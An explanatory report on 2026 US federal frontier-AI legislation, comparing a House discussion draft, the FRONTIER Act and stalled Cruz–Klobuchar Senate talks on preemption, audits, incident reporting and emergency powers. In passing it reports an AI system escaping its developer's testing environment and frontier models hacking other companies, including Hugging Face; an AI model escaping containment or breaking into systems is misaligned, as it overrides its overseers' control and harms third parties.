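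Auditors would be almost immune from lawsuits if a catastrophe followed. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an auditor that had followed the rules could not be liable at all. Without some protection, few firms might risk certifying a technology that could kill thousands of people. But the developer would choose and pay the auditor, and near-total immunity would remove one of the usual reasons for an auditor to give its client an unfavorable report. The auditor's main remaining reason to be strict would be the threat of losing its license.

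### CAISI, enforcement and whistleblowers

The Commerce Department created CAISI. The draft would establish it by statute for three years and authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, which Congress would still have to appropriate separately. CAISI would also receive fees from auditors and large developers. Its own standards and model testing would remain voluntary. Its compulsory powers would be licensing auditors, ordering extra audits and receiving reports.

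Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A large developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. The penalties for breaking the publishing and reporting rules would also apply to smaller frontier developers, unlike California's penalties. Courts could also order companies to comply.

The US attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in. California would lose its own rules but could help enforce the federal ones. A state would normally have to give notice before suing, and the federal government could intervene. If the US attorney general sued first, no state could sue the same company over the same violations while that case was pending. If a state sued first, a federal suit would pause the state's case, and a federal judgment that finally resolved the violations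 could end it. An administration friendly to a developer could use these rules to settle with it cheaply.

A drafting conflict might also hamper the states. When CAISI receives a company's information in the course of its duties, no government may use it "to regulate an activity" of that company. Those duties include receiving audit results, so a developer sued by a state over an audit's findings could argue that this clause bars the lawsuit. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend that, since the bill also gives states the reports and lets them sue, but they would need to fix the wording.

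The whistleblower section applies much more broadly than the frontier rules. It would protect any employer's current and former employees and contractors if they report violations of federal law related to AI. They could complain to the Labor Department, go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days, and win their jobs back with double back pay. Employers could not force them into arbitration.

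The draft's protection for people who report a danger that breaks no law is less certain. It refers to disclosures protected under the statute for federal civil servants, which covers substantial dangers to public safety, but doesn't explain how those rules would apply to a private company. These protections have no expiry date, but there would be fewer federal AI violations to report once the frontier duties lapsed.

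The bill would also create a National AI Research Resource to give researchers and small companies computing power and data, and would fund prize competitions, testbeds and AI education. Employers giving notice of mass layoffs would have to disclose when AI was a substantial factor, and the Labor Department would forecast employment in at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI. To improve security, the bill would extend the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information to 2035 and require large frontier developers to give maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for security work. It would also raise penalties for fraud committed with AI and order a study of government pressure on AI companies over speech.

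### The preemption clause, phrase by phrase

The clause would bar states and localities from acting to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" certain laws, whereas the 2025 budget moratorium would have banned only enforcement. Under this wording, California could not pass a new law on model development and wait to enforce it until the ban ended. It might not even be able to pass one that took effect only after the ban. An existing law would normally become enforceable again once the federal clause expired, unless the state had repealed it.

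The clause applies to a "law or regulation". As in the boating statute, those words should not block ordinary injury suits. The draft also separately preserves every remedy under state common law, which removes most of the doubt.

To be preempted, a state law must be one "specifically regulating" model development, and the courts would have to decide how much that phrase covers. The findings that introduce the clause and the official summary both describe its purpose as preempting state regulation "specifically targeting" model development. "Targeting" suggests that a legislature aimed at development, while "regulating" could also describe a law that controls development without aiming at it. A court would apply the operative word, "regulating," but a state could cite the findings to argue that the clause covers only laws aimed at development.

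The bill defines "development" as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it meets safety or capability thresholds for release. Pre-release safety testing is therefore part of development, so a state could not require every laboratory to test its models for bioweapons knowledge before releasing them.

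The last words, "any artificial intelligence model", may be the most important because they extend the ban on state rules to every set of weights produced by machine learning, including a bank's small credit-scoring model. The federal duties apply only to frontier models. The clause would probably displace a state law that specifically required banks to train credit-scoring models on representative data, and no new federal rule would replace it. For most AI models, the draft therefore resembles a much narrower version of the 2025 moratorium. It could also revive doubt about whether the Constitution lets Congress block state rules where it sets none of its own.

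The savings clause protects three groups of state laws. The first is laws of general applicability, along with common-law remedies. The second is laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model, including the distribution, offering and use of any product built on one. The third is laws that help a state carry out its role under the federal act. There is no separate exemption for child safety or civil rights laws, so they survive only if they fit one of these groups.

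The clause has no delayed start, but several of the federal duties do. If Congress had enacted the draft on 1 July 2026, the main dates would have been:

- 1 July 2026: States lose the power to regulate model development, and frontier developers must publish transparency reports with new releases.
- 28 December 2026: CAISI must have opened its channel for incident reports.
- 1 July 2027: Large developers must have published their frameworks and hired auditors.
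- 1 July 2029: The preemption clause, the publishing and reporting duties, the audits and CAISI's statutory basis all expire.

For up to a year, large developers would have no enforceable duty to publish a framework under either state or federal law. The one-year deadline could be hard to meet for audits, because Commerce would have 60 days to establish CAISI and three more months to appoint its director, leaving about seven months to write the licensing rules and approve the first auditors. The sponsors could close the gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

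The common expiry date is a better idea. Companies that wanted to keep their protection from state law would have to return to Congress within three years, and members could demand something in exchange. But the federal framework duty and audits would last only about two years unless Congress renewed them.

### Where development ends and use begins

The draft lets states regulate how people use AI but reserves regulation of how companies develop it for the federal government. DLA Piper's *US Federal* concludes that the preemption clause could override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois while leaving chatbot laws and other rules on use in place. The distinction between development and use is clear at the extremes. A limit on training compute regulates development, and a ban on using AI to reject tenants regulates use.

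A harder case is a state law that bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to children unless tests show that it does not encourage self-harm. A startup builds such a chatbot on another company's finished model by writing instructions for the model, adding a filter and testing the product. The state can enforce its law because the startup has not changed any weights and the savings clause expressly protects state laws on offering products.

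Suppose the chatbot fails the test, filters don't solve the problem, and the startup fine-tunes the model on better conversations. Under the draft, this makes the startup the developer of a new model, and the definition of development includes judging whether that model is safe enough to release. The startup could argue that the state is now regulating development. The state would answer that its law only sets a condition for selling to children, and that the startup chose to meet it by retraining.

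After release, the startup might retrain the chatbot every month. Each round produces new weights, which look like a new model with its own development period. But the retraining also happens after the product is on the market, and the savings clause protects state laws on activities after deployment. The draft does not specify whether such retraining counts as development or as activity after deployment.

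The state has the better argument in all three situations. Its law applies to anyone who offers the product, whether or not they train a model, so it does not "specifically" regulate development. Still, a company could raise a plausible defense in the second and third situations, and a lawsuit over it could last for much of the three-year ban.

The draft is also unclear about whether a company deploys a model by using it only internally. Its general definition of deployment requires giving a model to a third party, but the definition in the preemption section requires only making it "available for use". If a laboratory lets its own engineers use a new model to write code, that might count as deployment under the second definition, and states could regulate what happens after that. If it does not count, the model could remain "in development" for as long as the laboratory kept it in-house,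 and states could not specifically regulate its testing and further training during that time. The sponsors should specify whether internal use is deployment, since laboratories increasingly use unreleased models for AI research.

### Reception

In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors argued that AI policy would only be "built to last if it's written by both parties". They also made the familiar argument for uniform rules. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, said that 50 different state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete with China while doing little for consumers. In her view, the draft would set one standard for developing models and let states keep protecting children.

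House Democrats' own AI group, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, rejected the draft within hours of its release, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The commission added that many of the civil society, industry, labor and academic groups it had worked with thought the text could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. This was a serious problem for Trahan, who had already faced significant pushback over preempting state law, according to Roll Call. A bipartisan draft was valuable partly because it might bring the Democratic votes that earlier attempts had lacked.

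Labor unions and consumer advocates also objected, as Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That headline overstates the clause's effect, because most consumer protection laws are generally applicable or concern the use of AI, and the draft preserves both kinds. A more careful objection is that states sometimes need to regulate development to prevent harm in use. ARI, the advocacy group that attacked the distinction between development and use, made this argument on behalf of workers and children, and the chatbot example gives it some support.

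The workforce title offers unions little in return. Apart from the layoff disclosures, it consists mostly of data collection, forecasts, training and studies. For example, the draft calls for a study of how to help workers displaced by AI but creates no program to help them.

Some safety advocates thought the draft did too little about the most dangerous models, and several features of the text support that view. No official could block a release solely because an auditor found the safeguards inadequate, the audit reports would be secret, and the system would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. But the draft would also have created the country's first compulsory outside audits of frontier developers, which neither SB 53 nor the White House's voluntary accord includes. On catastrophic risk alone, the draft is stronger than SB 53 in several respects, provided that Commerce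 and CAISI are willing to use their powers.

The industry was also divided over the bill. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) lists industry groups among the opponents, alongside civil society and labor. Companies that build products on other companies' models would have gained little from preemption, because most state laws that affect them regulate how AI is used and would have stayed in force. The largest developers would have gained more, but in exchange they would have faced audits twice a year and penalties that grow by up to $1 million a day.

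The White House was another obstacle. It had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and only days earlier Trump had chosen voluntary reviews of new models. But the administration did use compulsion that same month, when it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to a model, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

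The draft had opponents in both parties' usual coalitions, and many observers doubted that it could get through committee or the House, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The sponsors replied that they had never presented it as finished. In their op-ed, quoted by Tech Policy Press in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), they called it "the start of a serious national conversation". Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supported it on the day of its release but conceded that it would not address every problem facing businesses and families.

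Seven weeks later, at the introduction of the FRONTIER Act, Peters said he had backed the draft so that the group could develop a better bill, and that advice from researchers, experts and civil society had made this possible. Obernolte's office presented the new bill in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) as part of the same broader framework. The bill would still set national rules for frontier developers, but it omits the draft's workforce and research titles.

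## The FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, grew out of the June discussion draft. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the bill as an updated version of the draft's Commerce Department provisions, revised over seven weeks of feedback. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model, a power the draft lacked. It would also indefinitely bar states from setting their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI.

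Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana and Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. The House referred it that day to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the referral as the latest action, and there is no sign of further action since. The bill will die when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

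### Three sizes of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text dated 22 July, keeps California's threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model. It sorts the companies that train such models into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the ones below it:

- A frontier developer has trained or started training a frontier model. There is no minimum revenue.
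- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period.

The middle tier would cover some companies that SB 53 does not count as large developers. A laboratory with $100 million in annual sales and a $2 billion research budget would be a large developer under the bill but not in California, where the threshold is $500 million in annual sales. A laboratory with billions in investment but no sales would avoid the heavier duties under both.

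Commerce could raise any of these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. That is a strange choice, given that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. If better algorithms keep giving models below the compute threshold dangerous capabilities, only Congress could lower it.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's. Both require the harm to come from a single incident, a requirement the June draft had dropped. The Act adds help with cyber weapons to the risks covered. It excludes information that people can already find in a similar form outside an AI model.

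### From training to release

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules, receive the reports and license auditors. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this person without a Senate vote. The bill does not mention CAISI, which would have done most of this work under the June draft.

Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers publish, whereas SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework contains. How much the bill adds to SB 53 on this point would depend on the regulations, since a lenient official could require little more than a description of existing practice.

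Suppose the bill has been law for two years, and a developer with $400 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over the past three years is building a new frontier model. Its duties would run roughly in this order:

1. Before it starts training, the company must have a current registration with the Under Secretary that names its main owners, and must have paid a fee. The Under Secretary has no stated power to refuse a registration, so this is not a license.
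2. It must have a published framework that covers the new model and meets the federal minimum. It has to follow that framework when it tests the model and decides whether to use it internally or release it.
3. While its staff use the model internally, it must send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, unless the two agree on another schedule.
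4. No later than the moment of release, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts about the model, its risk assessments and their results, and the part that outsiders played in them. If the company redacts anything, the Under Secretary gets the full version.
5. If a critical safety incident occurs at any stage, it must tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe so. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.
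6. If it later releases the model's weights or adds a feature that calls for a new risk assessment, it must publish another transparency report by the time of that change.
7. Every year it must renew its registration, review its framework and hire an outsider to audit whether it followed the framework. It has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If it makes a significant change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish a justification.

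Nobody in government has to approve the release. The company could publish a worrying risk assessment and release the model the same day if its own framework allowed it and Commerce did not intervene.

A frontier developer below the middle tier would have to produce only transparency reports and incident reports. Since it would not need a framework, it could probably leave the risk assessments out of its reports.

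The sponsors fixed several weaknesses in the June draft. The quarterly summaries are now compulsory. The definition of an incident no longer covers every safeguard failure, but it still covers theft of a model's weights and loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack if the models involved were above the threshold. In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Houchin cited an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week and said such incidents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors". The public would still learn little about them, because the reports are confidential and the Under Secretary would publish nothing about individual companies, only send Congress and the president an anonymized annual summary.

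The incident rules still have a flaw. The 72-hour duty applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule, which requires a report to law enforcement. A company could therefore argue that it never has to tell Commerce about the most urgent incidents, which are the ones most likely to warrant an emergency order.

Breaking the publishing, auditing or reporting rules could cost up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day. The US attorney general could sue, as could state attorneys general who opt in, though a federal suit would take priority over a state's. States that opt in would also receive the incident reports, so California could still learn about incidents through its attorney general.

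### Judging whether the safeguards are good enough

The annual audit would check whether a company kept its promises. Only very large developers would also need an independent verification organization to judge whether those promises are adequate. The organization would use the same test as the June draft, which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test is still hard to apply.

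The licensed verifier would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not soften them first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven more to give an opinion on whether the fixes are enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer would have to file its response with the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report. The June draft would have kept these reports secret. Publication would let customers and investors react to a bad report, though developers could redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which might cover much of what outsiders would want to read.

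A developer could still operate with safeguards that its verifier considers inadequate. The penalties apply to refusing access, failing to respond or misleading the government, not to rejecting the verifier's advice. But if the verifier finds that the shortfall poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary could suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a frontier model, with or without such a referral. This power covers frontier developers of every size and works in two stages.

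The Secretary first issues a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order. A provisional order lasts 45 days at most.

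To keep the restriction in place after that, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. Violating an order could cost $10 million per day for each violation, and a person who does so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the model's outputs.

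The word "imminent" limits the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material possibility of disaster. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen arguably presents that risk today, even if nobody is planning an attack. A company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the court would defer to the Secretary unless the order was arbitrary or unlawful. No court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims.

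The same section would also limit the government, since any federal official, including the president, would have to use its procedure to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. In June the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to a model. Under this bill, it would have had to follow the procedure to do that on catastrophic-risk grounds, but it could still have imposed controls for other reasons.

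### What states could no longer do

Section 9 bars states and localities from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- disclosing how a developer manages catastrophic risk, or what its tests for such risk show
- outside audits, certification or verification concerning catastrophic risk
- reporting incidents to a government body

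The clause would take effect on enactment and never expire. The June draft's ban would have lasted three years but covered all state laws specifically regulating model development. For instance, the draft would have blocked a state rule on the data banks use to train credit-scoring models, but the bill would not.

The savings clause protects four groups of state laws. States could keep generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, and rules on their own purchase and use of AI. They could regulate companies and people who use or deploy AI, provided they put no duties on developers about how to build, test or release a model. They could also pass any law specifically protecting minors from harm caused by the use of AI, even if it put such duties on developers. A state could therefore require a companion chatbot for children to pass a self-harm test, even if the company had to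 retrain the model. The June draft left it unclear whether states could do this.

According to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, which Trahan's office published, the clause is aimed at SB 53 and the New York and Illinois frontier laws. The word "new" makes the text less clear. California could argue that SB 53's duties aren't new because they were in force before the federal act, or that "new" means additional to the federal duties, so it could keep enforcing any state duties that match them. The first argument is weak because the summary names existing laws and the clause bans enforcing laws as well as adopting them. The second is more plausible. Congress could settle the question by deleting or defining the word.

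Whistleblower protections would probably survive, because all three areas concern what developers disclose and what outsiders audit, not how companies treat employees who speak up. The bill contains no whistleblower protections of its own.

The list also omits direct limits on AI. A state power to shut down a dangerous model, like the one in California's AB 1, is not a rule about disclosure, audits or reporting, and neither is a cap on the computing a company devotes to AI research. Read literally, the clause would displace California's lightest rules but let the state impose much heavier ones. A developer would argue that a state shutdown order conflicts with the careful federal procedure for emergency orders, and a court might agree under conflict preemption. The sponsors may not have intended to leave that question to the courts.

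The clause seems too broad in one respect. Its heading for the third area refers to frontier AI, but the text covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not limit them to frontier models or catastrophic risk. The clause could therefore displace a state law that required makers of diagnostic software to report AI errors that injured patients, and the bill would not replace that law with a federal duty.

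### Supporters and critics

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had worried about the reach of the June draft, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". He still wanted some flaws fixed and thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan collected his comment along with other praise, so the collection doesn't show how widespread support is. However, several of the people quoted had criticized the earlier text. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI found the bill "meaningfully better". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment liked outside evaluation because it would show what laboratories do with their models internally.

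Some supporters come from the side of the debate that usually resists regulation. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, approved of limiting oversight to a handful of companies. TechNet, which represents technology executives, responded to the bill's introduction by calling for a federal framework to evaluate national security risks and describing the June proposal as "a constructive starting point". Fathom, which promotes independent verification, welcomed the market for verifiers that the bill would create.

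ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* is the most detailed criticism of the bill. It objects that preemption would begin immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's text supports this objection, since very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after Commerce first licensed one with room for a client, and Commerce has no deadline for licensing anyone. SB 53 doesn't require audits, so California would lose nothing it has now from that delay. It would lose something from two other delays, because large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework and Commerce would have 180 days to open a channel for incident reports. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, also wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, which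 would be an easy change to make.

ARI also dislikes the missing expiry date and letting laboratories weigh the benefits of a risky release for themselves. The missing expiry date is the more serious problem because, without one, a future administration could raise the thresholds and weaken the framework requirements while the ban on state rules stayed in place.

The sponsors mainly answer critics of preemption by saying that they narrowed it, as Whitford's *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (2026) also reports. But in June, more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states had urged Congress to reject any preemption of state AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Trahan defends a "single, clear national standard" as part of the bargain for independent oversight, and Franklin argues that tying the duties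 to research spending spares startups. None of the sponsors' statements at the bill's introduction explains why the state rules should end before the federal ones begin. Subramanyam conceded that the bill was "not perfect" but said the country needed one that could pass this Congress.

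## The Cruz–Klobuchar draft in the Senate

While the FRONTIER Act waited in House committees, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating a different bill on frontier AI with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader. Their proposal would make AI developers legally responsible for guarding against catastrophes, let the federal government block the release of unsafe models, and stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. The talks stalled in late September 2026, and there is no sign that the senators have introduced a bill since.

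This is the draft that Reuters described that month. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) names the three senators as those discussing it. Cruz wrote on X that he was working with the other two on legislation.

The draft's text is not public, so outsiders know its contents only from press reports. AI labs and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft by 10 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Two Senate aides told Reuters about the duty of care and the override of state law. One aide and another person familiar with the talks described the power to block releases. On the record, the senators have said little more than that they want to address the gravest risks, though Klobuchar has also said that developers should have to work with government experts on testing. Any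 of the reported features may have changed since September.

Reuters also reported that the bill would cover the models with the most advanced capabilities, but did not say how the drafters would identify them. A test based on capability could cover powerful models that fall below SB 53's compute threshold.

### The duty of care

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm other people. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, and doctors owe one to patients. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the defendant owed them such a duty, was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and injured them as a result.

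Courts don't have a fixed list of reasonable precautions. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Skipping the precaution is negligent if B < P × L. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $5 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. It reduces the expected loss by $10 million, so a reasonable developer would install it. This test is hard to apply to frontier AI because nobody can estimate the probability of harms such as an AI-assisted epidemic with much confidence.

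Following industry practice helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though radios were not yet standard on tugs. By the same reasoning, an AI company might still be liable for weak safeguards even if its competitors' were just as weak.

The Senate proposal would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". The secretary could make these demands before anyone was hurt, whereas an ordinary negligence suit requires an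 injury. The reports don't mention a fine or any other penalty for a developer whose proof is unconvincing, although the government might block the model.

They don't mention private lawsuits either. If the final act didn't provide for them, victims probably could not sue under it, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that judges may not create a right to sue that Congress did not intend. Victims might still bring negligence suits under state law and cite the company's breach of the federal duty as evidence, but only if the override did not bar such suits.

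Other senators have proposed a duty of care that victims could enforce themselves. The AI LEAD Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would make developers liable when their failure to take reasonable care causes harm, including emotional distress. Hawley said it would let parents and other consumers sue (Reason, 2025). Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would also impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says this would move AI law toward product liability, the rules that make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. The Cruz–Klobuchar duty seems narrower because it covers only catastrophic risks and relies on the Commerce Department.

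SB 53 instead requires a large developer to describe its precautions, publish the description and follow it. A company could comply with SB 53 and still breach a duty of care if its framework honestly described weak protections against bioweapons. If it published nothing, it would violate SB 53 even if its protections were excellent and satisfied the duty of care.

Disclosure requirements and a duty of care would work well together, because a regulator needs to know what a company is doing before it can decide whether that is reasonable. If Congress replaced SB 53's disclosures with a duty of care alone, the secretary could still request the information, but the public, rival developers and outside researchers might never see it.

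### Blocking a release

The second element would let the government stop the release of a model it considers unsafe. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the senators were still discussing how much power to give the government.

The decision would probably fall to the Commerce Department, since its secretary would control the testing. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, an undated summary of a Punchbowl News report, says Anthropic objected to giving the department an "ongoing injunction power". An injunction is normally a court order, so there are two ways the power might work:

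- Commerce orders the company not to release the model, and the company sues to have the order lifted. The model stays off the market unless a judge suspends the order. Courts usually overturn an agency's decision only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, which favors the government in technical disputes.
- Commerce asks a judge for an injunction and has to persuade the judge that the model is dangerous enough to stop. This protects companies better, but a developer could publish the model's weights before the judge ruled, and no court could recall every copy.

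Reuters' account fits the first version better, because a company would be challenging a decision the government had already made. Punchbowl's word "injunction" suggests the second. The choice matters because a few months' delay can make an AI model obsolete.

The evidence would presumably come from the developer's own proof and the government auditors' tests. But the auditors would need the model before its release, and the reports don't mention any duty to notify the government of a planned release. Without that duty, Commerce might not learn of a dangerous model until the public did.

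Commerce would also need people who could run the tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department's AI testing center, CAISI, lost its director in July after only three months. The head of CAISI's parent agency took over temporarily.

The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders answers most of these questions. Those orders could also stop training and internal use, whereas the Senate power, as Reuters described it, covers only release. That would be a serious gap, because OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, and at least one was an unreleased prototype. A power to block releases would not have prevented the hack.

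There is still a good argument for writing a blocking power into statute, because the administration has already restricted models without such a law. When Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, members of both parties asked what legal basis it had, and a legal technology company sued. Lau and colleagues report that the department lifted the controls by the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. A statute could specify what the government had to prove and where developers could appeal. But it would constrain the government only if Congress also barred the use of export controls for the same purpose.

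### The override of state law

The third element would stop states from enforcing their laws on "certain risks" from AI models. An aide's examples included the risk that someone could use AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. The reports do not list all the risks or mention an expiry date or a savings clause. According to the reports, the override is in the part of the bill that deals with federal courts.

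The House bills divide authority by what a state law regulates, such as model development or audits. The Senate proposal would apparently divide it by type of risk. That would be awkward for SB 53, under which a large developer writes one framework covering weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

If the federal list covered only biological and nuclear weapons, California could argue that it can still require a framework on cyberattacks and loss of control. If the list matched California's whole definition of catastrophic risk, the state would probably lose the framework duty and most of its risk reporting. A requirement to publish a model's release date and supported languages might survive even then, because it doesn't govern any particular risk.

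It's also unclear whether "laws" would include common law. This matters more here than in the House bills because negligence is a common-law duty. A broad override, combined with a federal duty that only the commerce secretary could enforce, might leave victims of an AI-assisted attack unable to sue the developer. Nobody has reported that the senators intend this, and a savings clause like the one in the Great American AI Act would prevent it.

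### How the talks began and stalled

*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) attributes the bill largely to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned in early September that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His resignation explains the sudden urgency but probably not the bill's origin. Labs and advocacy groups were commenting on draft text within days of Coxon's announcement, so the senators had almost certainly already been working on it. Pressure for legislation had been growing since July, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other companies.

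Cruz had also been pursuing a larger package. On 20 July, the White House reportedly hosted a meeting between Trump and Senate Republicans, including Cruz, about an AI bill that would include the Kids Online Safety Act (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). Cruz then cancelled a markup (a committee session to amend and vote on a bill) that he had scheduled before the August recess. He said he wanted to focus on child safety, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

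On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called on Congress to pass national safety rules before it adjourned and to favor "meaningful action over policy perfection". The next day, Semafor's sources said the Cruz–Klobuchar bill was the only one with a chance before 2027 and that the senators might introduce it the following week.

Disagreements were public by 11 September. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that lawmakers differed over how far the bill should go, and that Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had raised concerns on X. Time was also short, since the House planned to sit for only one week and the Senate for three before the elections on 3 November.

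On 14 September, Thune told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without hurting the country in the AI race. Trump said the same day that the government already had adequate powers over technology companies, which suggested that he might not sign a bill with new rules. Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote that the window to act before the elections was "essentially shut".

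By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed that the committee would not act before the November elections (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement and that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck", the weeks between the elections and early January when the outgoing Congress still sits. He said this frustrated him.

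### What the senators and companies disagree about

The most visible dispute is over who tests the models and whether testing is mandatory. In the version Reuters described, the commerce secretary could send auditors but might not have to. Cantwell wrote that "meaningful legislation" would require the most powerful models to be tested by experts at the national laboratories, the federal research centers that include the country's nuclear weapons labs. An aide to her committee later said that judging whether a model can help design a weapon might take national security expertise, while outside firms might be better at testing whether AI agents deceive their operators.

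Klobuchar also wants developers to work with government experts. Cruz has said he would like "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety, without making clear who they would be. He has long been wary of giving government a large role in AI. In an earlier Senate Commerce Committee statement, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he praised the Take It Down Act, a bill he wrote with Klobuchar against fake explicit images, as "a tailored solution to a real problem". He contrasted it with many of the other AI bills before the committee. That history makes him a plausible partner for Klobuchar on a narrow bill.

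Cruz described the legislation as addressing biological and nuclear threats. Cantwell also wanted tests for sophisticated cyberattacks, and the summer's hacks made it hard to defend leaving them out. But if the bill overrides state law on the same risks that its federal duties cover, each risk Democrats add would displace more state law.

Cruz sees displacing state law as one of the main reasons to legislate. In his 2025 AI framework, described in Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025), he promised to prevent a "patchwork" of burdensome rules, and this fall he said any federal standard must address that problem. Klobuchar has not said publicly what she would accept. She voted to remove the 2025 moratorium, but that measure offered no federal safety rules in return.

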